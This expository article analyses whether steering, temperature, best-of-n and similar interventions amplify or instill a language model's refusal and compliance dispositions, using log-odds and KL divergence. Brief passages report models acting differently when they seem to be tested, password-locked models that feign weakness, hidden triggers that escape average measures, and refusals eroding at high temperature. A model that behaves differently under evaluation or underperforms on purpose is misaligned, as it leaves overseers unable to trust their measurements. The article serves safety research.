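# Interventions that amplify a language model's existing dispositions

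## How a language model gets its tendencies and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a given text is. Chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Models differ in their tendencies. For example, some refuse nearly every request for help with a crime, while others comply with a fair share of them. Developers and researchers can change an existing model's tendencies in many ways, and several of these methods seem to amplify tendencies the model already has rather than create new ones. This possibility matters especially for safety, because a method that works well on a well-behaved model might then do little for a badly behaved one. Assessing it requires knowing where the tendencies come from and how researchers measure them.

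### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model uses its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In pretraining, the first phase, the developer runs the model over books, articles, code and forum posts, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Predicting the next token well requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked multiplication requires the multiplication algorithm, and continuing a story requires some representation of what its characters want. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant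 is called a base model.

A base model can already serve as a rough assistant if the input is formatted as a dialogue, with a question in the user's turn and the assistant's turn left for the model to continue. The model is still predicting how a document continues. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, makes the model reliable in this role. It includes fine-tuning, where the model learns from example responses, and reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behavior fits the company's published statement of values.

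How much post-training adds is an open question. Marks and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short version for general readers, adds that the account may fit less well as post-training grows longer and more intensive, as it did during 2025. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) start from a similar picture in *Alignment Pretraining*. They use "alignment prior" to mean the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when it plays a given persona, and they found that pretraining data about AI shifts this distribution in ways that persist through post-training.

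### One model, many responses

To produce a response, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, has the model compute fresh probabilities, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

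Two runs on the same prompt can differ from the first word, with one starting an apology and the other starting instructions. The temperature, a setting that rescales the model's scores before they become probabilities, partly determines how often this happens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while at 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score.

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible response, and the user sees one response sampled from that distribution. Any particular response has little probability because the same answer can be worded in countless ways, so the useful quantity is the total probability of all responses of a certain kind. A disposition is this total for a certain kind of input, under stated sampling settings. Safety researchers mostly work with two dispositions, the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful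 requests a model declines, and the compliance rate, which is the share it carries out. The two rates need not add up to 100% because some responses partly decline and partly comply.

### Estimating a disposition

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to add up all their probabilities, so researchers sample some and count. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) put 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four fairly small open models. It collected twenty responses per request from each model, with five random draws at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Another language model sorted the 70,080 responses into refusals, partial answers and compliance. A second model also labeled the responses from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, classifying 83.1% as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as compliance.

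Model judges of this sort have largely replaced keyword rules, which look for phrases such as "I can't help". The reason, according to *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than seven million prompt-response pairs, is that keyword rules cannot handle soft refusals, partial help, or compliance that opens with a safety warning. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared a keyword detector with their model judge. The detector flagged under 1% of responses as unsafe, while the judge flagged 8 to 13%.

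A single answer can mislead, so each request needs repeated draws. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of Larsen's requests got more than one label over the twenty draws, and for Llama 3.1 8B a single draw matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Even twenty draws can miss a rare behavior. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time, there is a two-in-three chance that twenty draws contain no compliance, making the request look perfectly safe.

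An average over requests also hides how much the refusal rate differs from one request to another. The second judge gave all twenty of Llama 3.1 8B's responses the same label on 68% of the requests, and the first judge did so on 73%. The range of 18 to 28% above also comes from the first judge's labels. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than those in any other category, and the model complied with these requests 45.9% of the time. A refusal rate of 83% thus combines requests that the model almost always declines with others that it refuses about half the time.

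Some researchers do not use a judge. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. They recorded which action the model under test selected, averaging over eight prompt formats that varied the layout and the order of the options. This method suits base models, which do not reliably hold a conversation. However, the option a model picks from a list may not match what it would write unprompted.

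### What a rate leaves out

The measured rate of a behavior depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Zhou and colleagues gave 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025, first in a standard English wording and then as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of Chinese and English, and as an indirect or hypothetical question. The average rate of unsafe answers hardly changed between wordings, and no wording was the most dangerous for every model. But 5 to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe answer in at least one of the others. Repeating the standard wording would not have exposed this, since no request's label changed in the two models where they ran it five times at temperature 0.

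The judge also makes errors, and its error rate depends on the material. Zhou and colleagues' judge agreed closely with a human annotator. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges detect explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on adversarial prompts, which attackers design to get around a model's refusals. Compared with 6,442 human-verified labels, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

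Some judging errors are biased in one direction. In a check of 500 responses, *SARSteer* (2025) found 43 that the judge had marked unsafe but human annotators considered harmless. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. In a before-and-after comparison, an intervention that only made refusals longer and more explanatory could therefore raise the measured rate of unsafe answers without making the answers any more harmful.

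Tests can also miss behavior that appears only in other contexts. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the bare API and 99.53% of the time on Anthropic's website, where the same weights run with a system prompt. On suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single risky requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of long simulated conversations. The second test is stricter because one bad turn fails the whole conversation, but the first figure alone would still give a poor idea of how the model handles long conversations.

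A model may also behave differently when its internal states represent that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, were scored as cases where this awareness affected a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about the direction in which the choices changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the measured rates make the model look better than it is.

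### Log-odds

Comparing two rates is also difficult because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. The same influence on a model therefore changes the probability a lot in the middle of the range and very little near the ends. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
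|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, whatever the starting point. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, which become 1.65, or a probability of 62%. A probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.0204, which become 0.0336, or a probability of 3.3%. The two changes are equal in log-odds, but the first is 12 percentage points and the second is 1.3, so anyone comparing only percentage points would conclude that the influence had little effect in the second case.

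Log-odds also fit the way a model computes probabilities. In the simplest case, the first token decides between refusing and complying, and there are only two possible tokens, with scores *a* and *b*. At temperature 1, the token with score *a* has probability e^a/(e^a + e^b), so its odds are e^(a−b) and its log-odds are a − b. Adding 0.5 to *a* therefore adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Real responses are more complicated, but this is why it is reasonable to start by assuming that equal changes in log-odds reflect equal influences.

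The log-odds scale needs care near 0% and 100%, where it magnifies small errors as well as small effects. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 responses from two models. One judge found compliance in 5.6% of them and the other in 8.3%, so the choice of judge alone made a difference of 0.43 in log-odds, nearly as large as the step above. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) used four judges to label the responses of a model with a strong defense. The measured compliance rate ranged from 1.96% to 2.82%, a difference of less than one percentage point but 0.37 in log-odds.

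A small change in an average rate can also conceal a sizable change in the model's disposition toward each request. Suppose a model refuses one request 2% of the time and another 98% of the time, for an average of 50%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of each raises the refusal rates to 3.3% and 98.8%, for an average of 51%. The same change would raise the rate for a single request from 50% to 62%. Larsen's results show that many requests are near the extremes, so the best evidence comes from experiments that report results for each prompt.

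### Five interventions

The methods whose effects are in dispute act at different points in this process. Activation steering adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the numbers the network computes between input and output. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run the model. Lowering the sampling temperature shifts probability toward the tokens that already scored highest. In best-of-n selection, the model writes *n* responses to the same prompt and a scoring rule picks one. Training a model on its own outputs uses its earlier responses as new training examples.

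None of the five methods requires anyone to write out the desired responses for the model to copy, so it is plausible, but not proven, that they all work with dispositions the model already has. If one of them raises a model's refusal rate from 60% to 90%, an increase of 1.8 in log-odds, those two figures alone don't answer the main question, which is whether the method added a new disposition or strengthened an existing one.

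## What it means to amplify a disposition and what it means to instill one

An intervention that raises a model's refusal rate from 60% to 90% may have multiplied the log-odds of refusal by 5.4 or added 1.8 to them. Both fit the two figures, but in a model that starts at 30%, the same multiplication would lower the refusal rate to 1%, while the same addition would raise it to 72%. People use "amplify" for both kinds of change, and also in a looser sense, so the term must be defined before an experiment can test whether an intervention amplifies a disposition.

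### Three definitions

Let L be the log-odds of a response before the intervention and L′ the log-odds afterwards. The strictest definition is multiplication:

L′ = k × L, with k greater than 1

The log-odds L are 0 at even odds, so multiplying them by a factor greater than 1 makes positive values larger and negative values more negative. A model that usually refuses will refuse more often, and one that usually complies will comply more often. From here on, to "amplify" a disposition means to move it further from even odds in the direction it already leans.

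Another possibility is addition:

L′ = L + c

An intervention is a push if it moves every model by the same amount in the same direction. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) model steering as a push in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

The loosest definition of amplification is reweighting, in which an intervention only redistributes probability among responses that already had an appreciable share. People often have this in mind when they describe training as bringing out what was already there.

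| Starting refusal rate | After doubling the log-odds | After adding 1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 53.8% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 12.5% |

For the two models that start above 50%, both operations increase refusals, so an experimenter with noisy data could easily confuse the two operations. For the two that start below 50%, doubling makes the model less safe and adding 1 makes it safer. All eight changes count as reweighting if 5% is an appreciable probability, so the loosest definition does not distinguish the two columns. It still distinguishes reweighting from instilling, which means making a response likely when the starting model would practically never give it to such inputs.

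The definition of reweighting also needs a threshold for "appreciable". Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the formula that converts scores into probabilities gives every permitted response a probability above zero. In a literal sense, then, training never adds a response. They studied models that had learned from automatically checked answers, and counted a question as within a model's reach if at least one of *n* sampled answers was correct. Whether a question counts therefore depends on *n*. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts and an 81% chance in 16,384. Wu and colleagues used both numbers of attempts in different comparisons.

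Some evidence suggests that interventions mostly reweight a model's existing options. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, added directions to the internal activations of four open models and recorded which next tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that had ranked in the top 2.5% beforehand. Random directions gave the same pattern, which suggests that the limit comes from the context rather than the chosen direction. However, the top 2.5% is a generous criterion. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its top 2.5% contains about 3,200, most of which have almost no chance of appearing in a given place. A small change in the first few tokens can also lead to a response that was very unlikely as a whole.

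### The even-odds test

To tell whether an intervention amplifies a disposition or instills one, an experimenter can apply it to some models that already show the desired behavior more than half the time and some that show it less than half the time. If the first group improves and the second gets worse, the intervention amplifies. If both groups improve, the simpler explanation is that it instills the disposition.

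A real intervention may combine amplification with a push. Suppose it doubles the log-odds and then adds 1. A model at 5% falls to 0.7%, but a model at 30% rises to 33%, because adding 1 lowers the threshold between falling and rising from 50% to 27%. Testing only a model at 30% would therefore miss the amplification. With several starting points, the experimenter can plot the log-odds after the intervention against the log-odds before it. A pure push gives a line with a slope of 1, and amplification gives a steeper one. The height of the line where the original log-odds are 0 measures the push.

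A practical strength of the test is that a fall in the refusal rate is a fall on any scale, whereas the slope depends on the choice of log-odds. But three complications can make the result unreliable.

If an experimenter selects the models that scored worst on a noisy test, many of them will score better on a second test by chance, even without an intervention. This improvement can hide a real decline. The experimenter should therefore use one set of samples to select the models and a fresh set to calculate the "before" score.

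Averages are also unreliable here, which is another reason to look at results for each request. Suppose a model refuses half of the harmful requests 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 55%. Doubling the log-odds of refusal for each request changes these rates to 98.8% and 5.9%, and the average drops to 52%. The average falls even though it started above 50% and the intervention made the model more likely to give the response it already favored on every request.

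50% is the dividing line only when there are two kinds of response. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the time, helps partly 35% of the time and complies 25% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% doubles the log-odds between any two of the responses and gives 46%, 36% and 18%. Refusals become more common despite starting below 50%, because they were already the most common of the three. Where partial answers are frequent, the experimenter should exclude them and compare refusals with full compliance.

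### How percentage points mislead

Most studies report changes in percentage points, which can make a push look like amplification. If three weakly aligned models refuse 5%, 15% and 30% of harmful requests, adding 1 to each model's log-odds of refusal raises their refusal rates by 7.5, 17.4 and 23.8 points. All three received the same push, but the models that started safer gained more, so the intervention can seem to build on existing safety. Real amplification would have lowered all three refusal rates, because each model initially complied with most harmful requests.

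The pattern reverses at higher starting rates. A push of 1 produces its largest gain, 24.5 points, in a model that starts at 38%. A model that starts at 60% gains 20.3 points, and one that starts at 90% gains 6.1. The correlation between starting safety and improvement can therefore be positive or negative depending on which models the researchers included, and neither result establishes amplification.

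A small push changes a probability *p* by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and less than 0.05 when *p* is 5%. Shafran and Geva express the immediate effect of an intervention on a concept as the product of three factors: how sensitive the output is to the chosen direction, how well the direction matches the concept in that context, and "responsiveness", which is the square root of p(1 − p), where *p* is the total probability of the words that express the concept. Where responsiveness was low, the effect was 95% smaller. Some of that drop follows from the arithmetic of probabilities alone, so it is weak evidence that the models resisted the change.

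Psychologists have met the same problem in studying the truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. The effect, in percentage points, is usually largest for statements that about half of people believe, but this doesn't necessarily mean that repetition works best on ambiguous claims. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalyzed data from two earlier studies with a model in which every statement has a hidden plausibility score and repetition adds to it. They found that the boost could be the same for all statements on the hidden scale even though it varied on the probability scale. They also criticized plotting the effect against the average of the ratings before and after repetition, because that average already contains part of the effect. For the same reason,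 plots for language models should show the starting model's rate alone on the horizontal axis.

Aktepe and Heck's hidden scale comes from the normal distribution and differs somewhat from log-odds, especially near 0% and 100%, so a push that is constant on one scale is not quite constant on the other. Whether an intervention counts as a pure push therefore depends on the scale, and a modest deviation from a slope of 1 is only weak evidence that it is not a pure push.

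### What it costs to instill a response

A strong enough intervention can make almost any response likely. For example, adding 13.8 to a response's log-odds raises its probability from one in a million to one half. Amplifying a disposition and instilling one therefore differ in degree, so it helps to measure how far an intervention has moved the model.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old probability, and then average these logarithms over the responses that the changed model gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If there are only two outcomes and the intervention raises the probability of one of them from *p* to *q*, the formula is:

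KL = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two makes it 500,000 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 13.1. The changed model gives this response half the time and something else the other half. The probability of giving something else has halved, and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.7. Averaging the two logarithms gives a divergence of 6.2 nats. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this two-outcome formula as a lower bound. Sorting full responses into two groups can hide differences between the old and new distributions but can't add any, so the true divergence is at least as large.

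| Starting probability | Least KL divergence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 nats |
| 5% | 0.83 nats |
| 1% | 1.61 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.76 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.21 nats |

For rare responses, each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds about 1.15 nats to the change required. No point in this progression separates reweighting from instilling. The required change becomes infinite only if the starting probability is exactly zero, and the model's formula gives every permitted response a probability above zero.

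Removing a strong tendency also requires a large change to the model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) calculates the divergence needed to bring an option that a model favors down to even odds. The amount rises steeply as the starting preference approaches certainty, from 0.5 nats for a preference of 90% to 1.6 nats for one of 99%. A developer who limits how far an intervention may move a model therefore protects its strongest dispositions, including any bad ones.

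KL divergence is an average, so it can conceal the rare responses that matter most for coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore use the same ratio of probabilities to measure how often the model underrates a desirable response by a factor of *N* or more. They prove that best-of-n selection with about *N* samples succeeds if and only if this frequency is low.

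The divergence also doesn't show how much work a method requires. Even with a scoring rule that recognizes the one-in-a-million response perfectly, a developer using best-of-n selection needs about 693,000 samples per prompt for an even chance of finding it. A widely used formula for the divergence of best-of-n, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, gives 12.4 nats for that many samples, twice the true divergence of 6.2 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound and gives examples in which the true divergence stays well below it until the samples include a rare high-scoring response.

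An intervention can also be measured by the length of the instructions it must contain, which can be small even when the divergence is large. One short sentence in the prompt may be enough to make a model answer in French, which it would otherwise almost never do. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, applied this measure to the hypothesis that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. They searched for the shortest program that, given access to a model's weights, reaches a certain score. On a test of school mathematics, the pretrained models they used scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program that short seems too small to teach arithmetic. However,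 its length doesn't include the effort of finding it, and the researchers saw no principled length at which adaptation stops being superficial.

### Hard cases

Some models show a behavior only after a trigger. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that researchers fine-tuned to use certain skills when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Whether such a model has a disposition to use the skills is similar to a question philosophers have debated about a fragile glass in protective packaging, which would not break if struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Sungho Choi and others answer that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck but keeps the disposition to break when struck without packaging. That answer works well here, because a model's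 disposition is already relative to a kind of input. The model is strongly disposed to use the skills on prompts with the password and hardly at all on other prompts, so making it use them more reliably with the password is amplification, while making it use them without the password is instilling.

The choice of inputs also matters when someone plants a trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the divergence on those prompts is 6.2 nats, the average over all prompts is 0.0000062 nats, so a dangerous new behavior would look like no change. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a rule covering a small share of inputs contributes to average performance only in proportion to that share. The divergence should therefore be averaged only over prompts that contain the trigger.

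New combinations of old skills raise a different difficulty. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model has a 25% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its chance of producing a complete solution is 0.25 to the tenth power, or about one in a million. If training raises the chance at each step to 93%, the model solves the problem about half the time. This looks like reweighting at the level of steps, since each correct step was already fairly common, but like instilling at the level of whole solutions, since the model almost never produced a complete one. Dispositions, as defined here, concern whole responses, so reinforcement learning that discovered such a combination would count as instilling it. It is still true that the individual steps were reweighted, and this explains why the training could succeed at all, because partial successes were common enough to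 build on.

The last case is a skill that a model has but never uses. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent skill and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning. An intervention that brings out a latent skill instills a disposition, since the model would almost never have shown the skill before, but it teaches the model little. A single example may be enough. In their illustration, a model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which type of answer the user wants.

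Excess description length, a proposed measure, estimates how much generally useful information a model absorbs during training. For each new training example, it takes the model's prediction error before learning from that example and subtracts the finished model's error on fresh examples, then adds up the differences. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models and found that bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained weights instead, and found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

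Such results can show that a skill was latent, but a failed attempt to elicit a skill does not show that the model lacks it. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers hid skills in models and then tried to recover them. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skills and steering did not. Anyone who had tried only steering would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the skills. Vergara-Browne and colleagues face the same limit with their programs, because there may always be a shorter program that nobody has found.

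## Sampling temperature and sharpening

Temperature is the easiest of the five interventions to analyze because a short formula gives its effect on every token's probability. In a choice between two tokens, lowering the temperature makes the more likely one even more likely, which is amplification in the strictest sense. For whole responses, it may not amplify the most common kind, because the single most likely response may be of a different kind.

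### The temperature formula

The model gives each token *v* a score *s*(*v*), and at temperature 1 the token's probability is proportional to e^s(v). At temperature *T*, the software first divides every score by *T*. Since e^(s/T) equals (e^s)^(1/T), this raises each probability to the power 1/T, and dividing by the sum over all tokens *u* makes the results add up to 1 again:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

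The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the ratio between any two tokens *a* and *b*:

ln(p_T(a)/p_T(b)) = (1/T) × ln(p(a)/p(b))

If *a* and *b* are the only possible tokens, these logarithms are log-odds, and the equation becomes L′ = k × L with k = 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds and a temperature of 2 halves them.

| Probability at T = 1 | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
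|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.98% | 98.8% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 15.5% | 39.6% |
| 5% | 0.0008% | 0.3% | 18.7% |

No probability in the table crosses 50% as the temperature changes. As the temperature approaches 0, the leading token's probability approaches 100%, so a model that would start to comply 60% of the time at temperature 1 always does so at temperature 0. Low temperature is therefore not safe in itself. Temperatures above 1 move every choice toward even odds, which in this simple case would make a weakly aligned model refuse more often.

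### Sharpening whole responses

Sharpening can also act on complete responses. The power distribution raises the probability of each whole response *y* to a power α greater than 1 and then rescales:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of p(y | x)^α over every possible response. Sampling at a temperature of 1/α gives a different distribution, as Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They describe equating the two as a common misconception. The two seem equivalent because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

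To weigh a candidate for the first token, low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all responses that begin with it, then raises the total to the power α. The power distribution raises each response's probability to the power α before adding. Because of this difference in order, low-temperature sampling favors tokens with many possible continuations, even if each is unlikely, while the power distribution favors tokens that lead to a few very likely responses.

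Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate this with an imaginary model working out 2 + 2. The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing the other 60%. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%.

| | Starting model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans first | 40% | 16.5% | 55% |
| Answers correctly | 71% | 74% | 86% |

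The model prefers guessing to planning at the first token, and low temperature amplifies that preference. Sampling from the power distribution reverses it, because the most likely complete response is planning followed by the right answer, at 38%. Guessing is more likely overall, but its probability is split between a right answer at 33% and a wrong one at 27%.

Ji and colleagues also prove that the two methods differ only by a correction factor for each candidate token. To get this factor, raise the probability of each possible continuation to the power α and add up the results. The number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute this sum for a real model. Practical methods estimate it or avoid computing it.

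### When the likeliest response belongs to the minority

Suppose a model can refuse a request in only one way, with probability 30%, and can comply in seven ways, each with probability 10%. It complies 70% of the time, but its most likely single response is the refusal. Sharpening with α = 2 gives the refusal a weight of 0.3² = 0.09 and the seven compliant responses a combined weight of 7 × 0.1² = 0.07. The refusal rate rises to 56%, so the model now usually refuses. With α = 4, the rate reaches 92%.

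Ordinary low-temperature sampling gives the same figures if all eight responses start with different tokens. If the seven compliant responses share a first token, that token has a probability of 70%, against 30% for the refusal's first token. A temperature of 0.5 then lowers the refusal rate to 15.5%, and a temperature of 0.25 lowers it to 3.3%. At a temperature of 0.25, a 30% refusal rate can therefore become 92% or 3%, depending on where the responses diverge.

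Temperature multiplies the log-ratio between two tokens exactly, but it doesn't necessarily multiply the log-odds of a disposition, because a disposition combines many responses. If a refusal rate started below 50% and rose when the temperature was lowered, it would fail the even-odds test even though every choice between two tokens followed the amplification formula.

The example is extreme, but refusals are more uniform than most text. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined 91 refusals that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful requests at temperature 0. Of these, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". A compliant response might open with a title, an offer to help or the first line of the requested text. If this pattern is general, lowering the temperature favors refusals and raising it works against them. In the example with eight different first tokens, a temperature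 of 2 lowers the refusal rate from 30% to 20%, whereas halving the log-odds of refusal would have raised it to 40%.

### Refusals at high temperature

Howard and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 2,650 prompts, of which 1,300 called for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer. For each prompt they recorded the response at temperature 0, then drew ten samples at each of three higher temperatures. Three judge models labeled the responses by majority vote.

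For prompts that the models refused at temperature 0, an average of 91.9% of samples at temperature 2.0 were still coherent refusals. However, depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. At temperature 1.0, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%. A non-refusal is not always harmful, since some of the refused prompts were harmless.

An average of 91.9% may seem high for a setting that halves log-odds, but Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern on harmful prompts that it refused at temperature 0. Excluding incoherent text, 95.7% of its samples were refusals at temperature 1.0 and 93.7% at 2.0, whereas halving the log-odds of 95.7% gives 82.5%. Differences between prompts could account for most of the gap. For example, if the model refused nine prompts in ten 99.99% of the time and the tenth 57% of the time, it would average 95.7%, and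 halving the log-odds for each prompt would lower the average only to 94.5%.

The experiment also departs from the pure formula because every model ran with truncation, which discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Without effective truncation, high temperatures mostly produce nonsense. In a pilot with Llama 3.1 8B's standard truncation, an automatic detector flagged 99.97% of responses at temperature 2.0 as degenerate, so the researchers switched to another truncation method for that model.

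If high temperature only pulls choices toward even odds, some prompts that a model answered at temperature 0 should get refusals at 2.0. Howard and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but their totals imply an upper limit on the share of samples for these prompts that turned into refusals or incoherent text. The limit ranges from 2.2% to 5.4% in six of the models and is 13.2% in Qwen3.8-27B, which produced more incoherent text. In all seven models, the share of refusals lost was larger than this limit, so the changes probably ran in both directions, but not equally.

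The uniform wording of refusals may explain the imbalance. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused at temperature 0, 43% of samples at temperature 2.0 departed from the original opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Among the responses that were still refusals, the share with a standard opening fell from 75.8% at temperature 1.0 to 51.1% at 2.0.

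When a model answered a prompt harmlessly at temperature 0, only 0.72% to 1.40% of its samples at temperature 2.0 were harmful. The main risk from high temperature was therefore that models would answer prompts they had refused at temperature 0.

To preserve refusals at high temperature, Howard and colleagues start each response at temperature 0 and keep it if it begins as a refusal. Otherwise, they discard the opening and sample again at the high temperature. This raised the average share of refusals preserved to 98.3%. They note that the method adds no protection on harmful prompts that the model already answers at temperature 0.

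In Larsen's experiment, the share of requests whose label changed among five random draws rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, averaged over four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where the responses should have been identical. Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the same text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests. Rounding differences in the hardware probably explain part of the label changes at temperature 0, and inconsistent judging explains some of the rest.

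Compliance did not rise as responses became less consistent. Of the four temperatures Larsen tested, 1.0 had the lowest compliance rate, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some responses at this temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. The models may also have occasionally refused requests at 1.0 that they complied with at 0, as the formula predicts. The average compliance rate is consistent with both explanations. Repeated attempts were still a risk. Among the 454 model-request pairs with at least one compliant response in twenty, a user would typically have needed about two attempts to get one.

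### Power sampling and reinforcement learning

Research on the power distribution has concentrated on reasoning, where a right answer is easy to check. Karan and Du proposed that much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning is sharpening, and that better sampling from the starting model could replace it. Their method, power sampling, starts with a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it at low temperature, and decides whether to keep the new version. The decision depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, each raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step is to produce each version. The unknown sum Z(x) cancels in this ratio. With enough rewrites, the results follow the power distribution.

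They tested the method with α = 4 on benchmarks including MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. They compared the results with those of the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
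| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics with the Qwen model and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, is a poor test of the claim, because reinforcement learning barely improved its mathematics and made its programming worse. Power sampling raised Qwen's MATH500 score by 25.2 points but generated almost nine times as many tokens as a single response. Low temperature alone raised the score by 19.4 points with no extra computation. Whether reinforcement learning does more than sharpen also depends on how many problems a model can solve in repeated attempts.

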